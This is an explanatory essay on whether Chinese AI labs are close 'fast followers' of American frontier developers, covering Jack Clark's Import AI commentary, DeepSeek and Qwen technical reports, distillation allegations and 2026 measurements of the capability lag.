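# The thesis that China is a close fast follower in frontier AI

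## What Clark argues, and the views he argues against

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at any given time, come from a handful of companies, most of them American. Chinese companies and universities build similar models, usually some time later. The length and cause of this delay matter for trade policy and for whether it makes sense to speak of an AI race at all, and Western observers disagree widely about both. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has argued since 2021 that Chinese laboratories are better than outsiders tend to assume and sit close behind the frontier. He has called them "fast followers", competitors that reproduce the leader's advances soon after they appear but don't usually make them first.

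### Import AI and its author

Clark makes the case in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research that reached its 465th issue in July 2026. In a typical item he summarises what the researchers behind one paper built and how it scored, then adds a short passage headed "Why this matters". His opinion of Chinese AI is spread across these passages, a few sentences at a time. The papers give him engineering detail that a table of scores lacks, but they include only what the researchers chose to publish, and he mostly relies on developers for the scores themselves.

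He is also an interested party. In mid-2025 he was Anthropic's head of policy. By April 2026 he was its head of Public Benefit, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, while many of its Chinese competitors release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic also lobbies for stronger US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related services to China. Stronger controls are the first recommendation in the *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), which he gave to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

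Clark's company wants AI chips withheld from Chinese labs, and the belief that a lack of chips holds those labs back supports that position. Praising a cheaper rival serves the company less well, and Clark was already praising Chinese models in spring 2021, well before the US first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022. His interest is therefore a reason to scrutinize his claims about chips more closely than his claims about talent.

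### The thesis and where it came from

Together, the items amount to an argument that Chinese researchers are as competent as Western ones, that their main handicap is compute (the computing power a developer uses to train or run a model), and that the gap is therefore short. The gap is the number of months between a leading model's release and the release of a follower's model that scores as well.

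One of these claims can be true without the other. A lab with excellent researchers could still be two years behind because it lacks chips, while a mediocre lab could be only three months behind because it copies well, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A short lag is therefore weak evidence of competence unless we know how the lab achieved it, and Clark bases his case for competence more on what he finds in the papers than on the length of the lag.

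Clark's early coverage of this theme focused on model size. Reviewing M6, a model for text and images from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, Clark (2021), in *Import AI 239*, saw its scale as a sign of "maturing capabilities" in Chinese organisations, though the version with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) relied on training code from the American chipmaker Nvidia. PanGu, from the telecoms company Huawei, followed two months later. It had about 200 billion parameters, against 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3, and Clark (2021), in *Import AI 247*, announced that China had finally trained its own GPT-3. But comparing parameter counts favoured PanGu because, as Clark noted, Huawei had trained the largest version on far fewer tokens (the word fragments that such models read) than OpenAI had used.

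At this stage China was one case among several. VentureBeat's 2021 article *AI Weekly China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* reports that Clark used the phrase "model diffusion" to describe many states and companies building their own versions of GPT-3. The article's main example was Wu Dao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but it also included Russian, French and Korean projects. By the following spring Clark was singling China out. A large group of researchers, many with government links, had published a position paper on very big models. In *Import AI 290*, Clark (2022) found the paper's content ordinary but thought its publication was important as a statement of intent.

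The label appeared in August 2022, when Clark introduced Huawei's code-writing model PanGu-Coder in *Import AI 299* as one more illustration of the "'fast follower' nature of Chinese labs". The inner quotation marks are his, and "fast follower" is a common business term. PanGu-Coder came out about a year after Codex, a similar OpenAI model, and Clark found that surprisingly fast. In the same issue, he called Tsinghua's GLM-130B the best public open-source language model in the world. The models it outperformed included the original GPT-3, which was by then two years old.

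Clark brought compute into the argument in late 2023, after the start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B. The model scored 76.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 scored 68.9. In *Import AI 348*, Clark (2023) wrote that 01.AI could become a credible frontier developer if it managed to scale up "despite the tricky domestic compute situation". In January 2024, in *Import AI 356*, Clark (2024) discussed the first language model from DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company. It beat Llama 2 on most English tests and all the Chinese ones, but he ranked it a distant second to GPT-4 on three further tests. GPT-4 was already ten months old, so DeepSeek was more than ten months behind on those tests. Clark concluded only that many teams around the world now knew how to build such a system from start to finish.

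DeepSeek-V2 moved him further four months later. In *Import AI 372*, Clark (2024) was impressed by the engineering. DeepSeek's staff had rewritten low-level software for their Nvidia chips, a skill he regards as rare, and had invented a way to compress the working memory that a model needs while it answers. He concluded that despite the export controls, China had "numerous talented teams" capable of invention as well as development. He made a similar argument that year on a panel with Alex Wang of Scale AI and the AI researcher Andrew Ng at the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of technologists and lawmakers in Washington. *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast that carried the recording, summarizes the panel's view as being that papers from Tsinghua were just as impressive as those from American universities.

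### From Hunyuan-Large to Kimi K3

Clark stated the thesis most compactly in November 2024, when he wrote in *Import AI 391* that "competency is everywhere, it's just compute that matters". He was discussing Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from Tencent, the company behind WeChat. The model has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at any one time. By Tencent's figures, it beat Meta's widely used Llama 3.1 405B on several tests, including MMLU and two mathematics tests.

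He backed this with an estimate of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a training run performs. Clark placed Hunyuan-Large between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and many Western frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26. The gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of a hundred, so "about ten times less" is a fair but rough reading. A common rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, allows a rough check on a similar model, DeepSeek-V2. It had 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the bottom of Clark's range for Hunyuan-Large.

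Clark then argued that with Western amounts of compute, the same team "might" build a model that competes with the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also described those closed models as the product of far more experience, which is hard to square with the claim that compute is the only key difference. He warned that Chinese labs "have sometimes been known to juice their evals", meaning inflate their test results, but he thought Tencent's paper was too measured for that. Still, Llama 3.1 scored higher than Tencent's model on two of the harder tests, and a model tuned to the familiar tests would show the same pattern.

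Two months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI had started this line of work with o1 the previous autumn. R1 broadly matched o1 on a range of reasoning tasks, and Clark wrote in *Import AI 397* that this challenged the idea of a significant Western lead. He was more struck that the method looked so simple and that DeepSeek had published it along with the model.

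By June 2025 he was more reserved. Anthropic had run R1 and an updated version from May through tests that it uses for dangerous capabilities, and Clark told Congress that both were about six months behind the US frontier when they came out. On some public tests the update had seemed to approach the frontier. On Anthropic's it did not:

- On a task that required speeding up the training of another AI model, the original R1 achieved a median gain of 0.4 per cent and the update 8.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic had released in October 2024, reached 26.25 per cent, and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reached 200.
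- On tests related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the score rose from about 17 to about 22 points out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80.
- On ten hard hacking challenges the update did better than the original, but Claude Sonnet 3.6 still beat it on six.

The update came out seven months after Claude Sonnet 3.6 and often failed to match it, so "about six months" seems, if anything, to understate how far behind DeepSeek was. R1 outscored the newest Claude models only on the hardest questions in a test about biological weapons. Anthropic chose and ran the tests, supplied the models for comparison, and reported the results in testimony that asked for tighter controls. The tests were not public, however, so DeepSeek could hardly have tuned a model to them.

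The testimony does not necessarily contradict what Clark had written in January. A six-month lag fits the description of a fast follower, and matching o1 on reasoning tasks is compatible with trailing elsewhere. But Clark now emphasized the size of the remaining lead, whereas in January he had stressed how small it was.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that it narrowed the gap between Chinese and Western models, typically matching or trailing Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading American models. He added that its brittleness made him suspect "benchmaxxing", slang for optimising a model for known tests so that its scores overstate its general ability. Elsewhere in the issue he wrote that open-weight models in general can look strong on the surface but lack some of the closed models'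 ability to generalise. Clark published this early verdict within days of the launch, before Moonshot had released the weights or a research paper, and he named no particular failure that would let a reader check his suspicion.

### The rival views

Before 2025 the usual view was that China trailed by years. Semafor's *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, from February 2023, called the country "largely a follower" whose labs had often built on new American models roughly one to two years later. Clark had estimated a similar gap six months earlier, putting PanGu-Coder about a year behind Codex, but he thought a year was fast, while Semafor took the delay as proof that the US was the trailblazer. After R1 had shaken the assumption behind the usual view, the think tank CSIS wrote in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that conventional wisdom had given the US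 a decisive advantage, partly because its firms could afford enormous amounts of compute. Clark agrees that America leads in compute but disputes that the lead is decisive.

The launch of Kimi K3 led some commentators to the opposite view, that China has drawn level. The day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead was gone, citing a coding test on which K3 beat both top American models and a price 40 per cent below that of Anthropic's previous flagship. A month later, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed K3 at the forefront of global AI, though it based this on third place in one index, behind two Claude models. Axios also wrote that K3 had caught up with models that defined the frontier "just weeks ago", which is still a lag, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer systems on the way. It added that K3 may have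 relied heavily on American technology. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that Moonshot almost certainly trained the model on American chips and probably distilled American models. If so, K3's scores would not show that China could have caught up alone.

In *The State of Chinese AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) accepts that the lag is short but doesn't think it means much. The essay calls its position an "extreme bear case". Gwern argues that many smuggled chips reach China but end up scattered, a dozen here and a thousand there, while training a frontier model requires one owner to run a huge, tightly integrated cluster for months. Chinese labs therefore refine existing models and copy the latest Western results, which doesn't require betting on an unproven idea. Few people there have reason to make such a bet, because investors can pursue a failed founder's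 personal savings and commercial success attracts political danger. Gwern concludes that China will match any given achievement only after the frontier has moved on, and so will always seem to be "just 6 months behind".

Gwern and Clark would predict much the same lag for any given year, but they disagree about what would happen if the chip restrictions were lifted. Clark thinks Chinese teams with equal compute might compete with the best, while Gwern expects little to change overall because he thinks the will is lacking. The restrictions are still in place, so this disagreement hasn't been tested directly.

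Gwern did offer some indirect tests, as questions for readers to ask themselves later. One was whether, in 18 months, they would be using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better than any Western one. That date fell in May 2026, and even K3, two months later, trailed the best American models by Moonshot's own account. Another was which country, in six months, would have produced the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate. The bear case did worse on this question. DeepSeek published R1 within three months, and people were soon applying its recipe to American models, although OpenAI had originated that kind of model. Gwern also asked where China's home-grown breakthroughs were, but Clark had described one six months earlier, in the item on DeepSeek-V2. Gwern reads no Mandarin and does not claim great confidence in the argument.

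## How Chinese labs stay close: the DeepSeek and Qwen evidence

Chinese labs might stay close because their researchers invent more efficient methods, because training costs are falling for every lab, or because they copy American models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are good test cases for these explanations because the company published a detailed account of how it built each.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saves compute and memory

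DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In an ordinary "dense" model every token passes through every parameter. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few. In V3 a layer has 257 experts and works as follows:

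1. It compares the token's internal representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, with a reference list for each of 256 experts, and gives every expert a score.
2. It sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It adds up their outputs, weighted by score, along with the output of one more expert that processes every token.

Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would have needed 18 times as much.

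With this design, a few experts often get most of the tokens while the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers typically add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which eight experts the layer picks. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

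V3 also needs less memory while it answers. For every earlier token, a language model stores a "key", which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a "value", which carries its content. Each V3 layer has 128 attention units, with 128 numbers per key and 128 per value, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores 576, about 57 times fewer. Of these, 512 are a compressed list from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and the other 64 encode position. The advantage over rival models is smaller, because many of them already save memory by sharing keys and values between attention units.

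DeepSeek did most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so the software must rescale the numbers to fit, and a single huge value in a large table can cause small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek rescaled small blocks separately, so an outlier affects only its own block. The chips also add up long 8-bit sums imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. The engineers therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products and kept sensitive steps, such as the selection of experts, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

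DeepSeek introduced the compressed attention in V2. Mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit training already existed, though the company reports that nobody had previously shown 8-bit training to work on a model this large. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the first export controls. To cope with the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle these exchanges.

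### What $5.576 million paid for

V3 became famous for its training cost. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the final tuning (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The company stated that this total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. V3's final tuning used outputs from an early R1-type model, and the total almost certainly leaves out the cost of making that model, because R1-Zero, the first of the type that DeepSeek published, took 101,000 GPU-hours to train, twenty times the entire allowance for V3's final tuning.

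DeepSeek ran the training on 2,048 H800s, but outsiders think it had far more chips. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. If these estimates are roughly right, the widely cited training cost is less than one per cent of what DeepSeek had spent on servers.

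Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the excitement that month in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He praised V3's engineering but argued that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was weaker, which he thought was worth another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his rough figure for Sonnet, so on his numbers V3 was on trend at best.

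V3 looks more exceptional beside Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model Meta had released five months earlier. Training Llama on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times as much compute as V3 used, yet DeepSeek ranked V3's base version above it. Five months of Amodei's trend would account for less than a twofold difference in compute. Some of the remaining difference is because Meta chose a simple design to keep training stable.

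A general fall in costs also can't explain why a poorer lab keeps up with a richer one. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, if both sides benefit equally from an improvement, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. At Amodei's rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level about 20 months late if it only waited for training to get cheaper. He put V3 only seven to ten months behind. Either DeepSeek's compute gap was much smaller than tenfold, or engineering and copying made up the difference.

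### How DeepSeek trained R1, and what 800,000 examples did

R1 gives a better test of copying, because OpenAI already had a reasoning model, o1, when DeepSeek built its own. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial experiment, R1-Zero, in which the base version of V3 was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and software checked them against the known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek's method saves memory and compute because it doesn't need the second model that the standard method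 uses to predict rewards.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps. But it mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages:

1. The team collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned V3's base version on the result.
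2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate many more solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

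R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1. R1-Zero had already come close to that score, so the later training stages mainly made the model more readable and better at following instructions. R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000 to train at the same $2 an hour, in addition to the cost of V3.

This recipe doesn't require another company's model, so R1 is good evidence of DeepSeek's competence. But OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the approach was worth pursuing. V3 may also have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. Guo and colleagues write that they trained its base version only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but they found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of this training.

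The team then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Qwen and two from Llama, on the roughly 800,000 examples from stage 3. The Qwen models became strong reasoners, as the following scores show (in per cent; GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last two rows are OpenAI models for comparison):

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's examples | 72.6 | 62.1 |
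| Qwen 14B, same | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, same | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, same | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 |

A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but well below it on science, so distillation transferred some skills far better than others. It also took little data. The 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion, a tiny fraction of V3's training data. DeepSeek had shown that it could produce a reasoning model without a teacher model, and that a lab with a teacher needs little data to produce one.

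### Qwen, and the case for data

Alibaba's Qwen family owes its strength more to data than to clever design. In *Import AI 392*, from November 2024, Clark wrote that the main innovation in Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, was more data. Alibaba had trained the underlying Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, then trained the coding model on 5.5 trillion more, mostly code. Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion. Qwen2.5-Coder's scores approached or beat those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on some coding tests. Clark repeated his view from the week before that Chinese teams mainly lacked compute, and added that they evidently had the data as well.

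The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) complicates his compute argument. It lists six model sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, each trained on the full 5.5 trillion tokens. Including the 18 trillion tokens from earlier training, the largest would have taken about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3. Using that much compute on a small model makes sense for a product that customers will run on their own machines, but a company with barely enough compute to train would not do it. Alibaba also used an earlier Qwen model to write part of the training data, which shows that labs can distil their own models as well as other people's.

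Clark thought the test scores were probably genuine because so many people used Qwen; one small version had 26.5 million downloads. The downloads are decent evidence that the small models are useful, but they don't show whether the largest matches Claude. In late 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, based a model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen. In February 2026 Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, but by April Epoch AI saw signs that the company was moving towards closed releases.

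### The copying charge

American companies and officials spent much of 2026 arguing that distillation of American models lay behind these results. In February OpenAI told the House committee on China that it had evidence that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, as Defense One (2026) reported. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get training material from Claude, with more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

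Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would supply the kind of worked solutions that R1's smaller offshoots learned from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic said it traced the accounts through technical records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

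The US government took up the charge in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). However, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman as saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA alleged in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale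 Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

None of the three accused labs had answered Anthropic's charges when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that China's Commerce Ministry had called the September allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry had made both points in July. They fit poorly together, because saying that everyone distils defends the practice without denying it. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, but objects to competitors doing it covertly and against its terms.

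Anthropic and Clark both have a stake in this. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models and that observers wrongly treat that progress as proof that export controls fail. The claim is awkward for Clark because his case for Chinese competence rests on the same labs' papers. The timing of DeepSeek-V2 helps him somewhat. It first convinced him that Chinese teams could invent, and it came out in May 2024, before the period the agencies describe. Tencent, whose Hunyuan-Large prompted his most concise statement of the thesis, is also not among the six companies.

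### How much copying could explain

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven labs by October, but that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

As a rough comparison, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to turn Qwen and Llama into reasoning models. Moonshot's exchanges come to four times those 800,000 examples, and MiniMax's to sixteen times. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's final training. That is under one per cent of the tokens used in V3's main training run, so it could not replace most of that training. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it caught on its own models.

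Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar performance with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less, but the evidence is thin. The Qwen models trained on R1's examples saved far more than that on mathematics but much less on science. Olmo 3, an American open model trained partly by distillation, beat comparable models using a sixth as many tokens. Distilled models may also be more prone to benchmark tuning, and a lab that wants a strong reasoning model still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

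Labs also learn from rivals without using their models. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and a lab that knows something is possible can assign people to work out how. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, and academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Epoch AI doubts that this spread of ideas can offset a tenfold compute gap. A lab that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival can learn from DeepSeek's papers too. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could learn everything they needed from other labs.

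If distillation cuts the compute a lab needs by a factor of three to five, as Epoch AI guesses, then on Amodei's trend the 20-month lag that goes with a tenfold compute gap would shrink to six to ten months. Copying alone could therefore account for a gap as short as the six months Clark described to Congress, but better engineering could save the same amount of compute. For DeepSeek in 2024 and early 2025, the published methods make engineering the better explanation. Copying probably contributed much more at MiniMax, whose campaign involved 13 million exchanges and followed Claude's release schedule.

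## How many months behind the Chinese models are

Clark estimated in 2025 that Chinese models were six months behind, and measurements from 2026 range from about two to ten months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on the US government's tests.

### How a lag is computed

An evaluator runs the follower's model and a series of older leading models on the same tests, then looks for the earliest leading model that scored at least as well. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking skills in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese open-weight models, V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

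The main test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Some suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while eight require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2's results were closest to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 sequential steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. That is a lag of 204 days, or 6.7 months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep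 a long plan going.

Even the choice of dates changes the estimated lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out, but it had offered the model through its own service since 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. If the lag is instead counted to the current date, it had reached 93 days by 3 December and would keep growing until someone released a better open-weight model.

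### The measurements compared

Some evaluators combine many tests into one index, as Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index. Raschka used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps scores comparable over time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) applied Epoch's approach to hacking alone.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares AI models using a statistical model from educational testing, treating the AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI (2026) estimated these values from the results and put V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 14, so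 on a task where V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI repeated the analysis in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Another comparison, from about May 2026, measured the gap separately on 17 benchmarks. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same, usually at intervals of five percentage points. The gap was about twice as long on benchmarks whose questions are private.

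| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine tests in five fields | about 8 |
| About May 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 |
| About May 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | about 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 |
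| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| Average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December |

These figures are all less precise than they look, because a small error in a score can move the lag by months. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before K2.6, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months before it. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, which is well within Epoch's margin of error, its lag would be measured from GPT-5 instead of Gemini 3 Pro and would be over three months longer.

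Epoch's two summary figures are also hard to reconcile. Epoch puts the average gap at four months, or 8 points, and compares those 8 points to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months.

Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64. In the 17-benchmark comparison, which predates K3, the gap was smallest around R1's release and had grown since.

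The gap is hard to measure partly because tests stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* divides the history of open models into eras, each with its own benchmarks, because the multiple-choice questions that separated models in 2023 later became too easy. CAISI's three mathematics tests have also become too easy. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on each and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so the tests are of little use for measuring the gap between the two.

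### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Before K3, American officials and AI executives were reassured by estimates that put China six to twelve months behind, Axios reported. In July 2026, Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It also placed second on the Vals AI index and third on the Artificial Analysis index, both run by outside evaluators, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Interconnects judged that open models had not been this close to the frontier since R1.

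Counting back Raschka's 95 days from 27 July, the date Moonshot had promised for K3's weights, gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. K3 was therefore roughly level with the best American model of the spring. Artificial Analysis soon compared K3 with a newer model. Its *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* gives Opus 5 51 points and K3 44.

K3 did much worse at hacking. In a joint assessment published on 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading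 American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two best American models completed it six and seven times. The institutes called the results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months.

K3.1 Pro, released in October, is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. On the day it came out, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had given it 55 points. That was three behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

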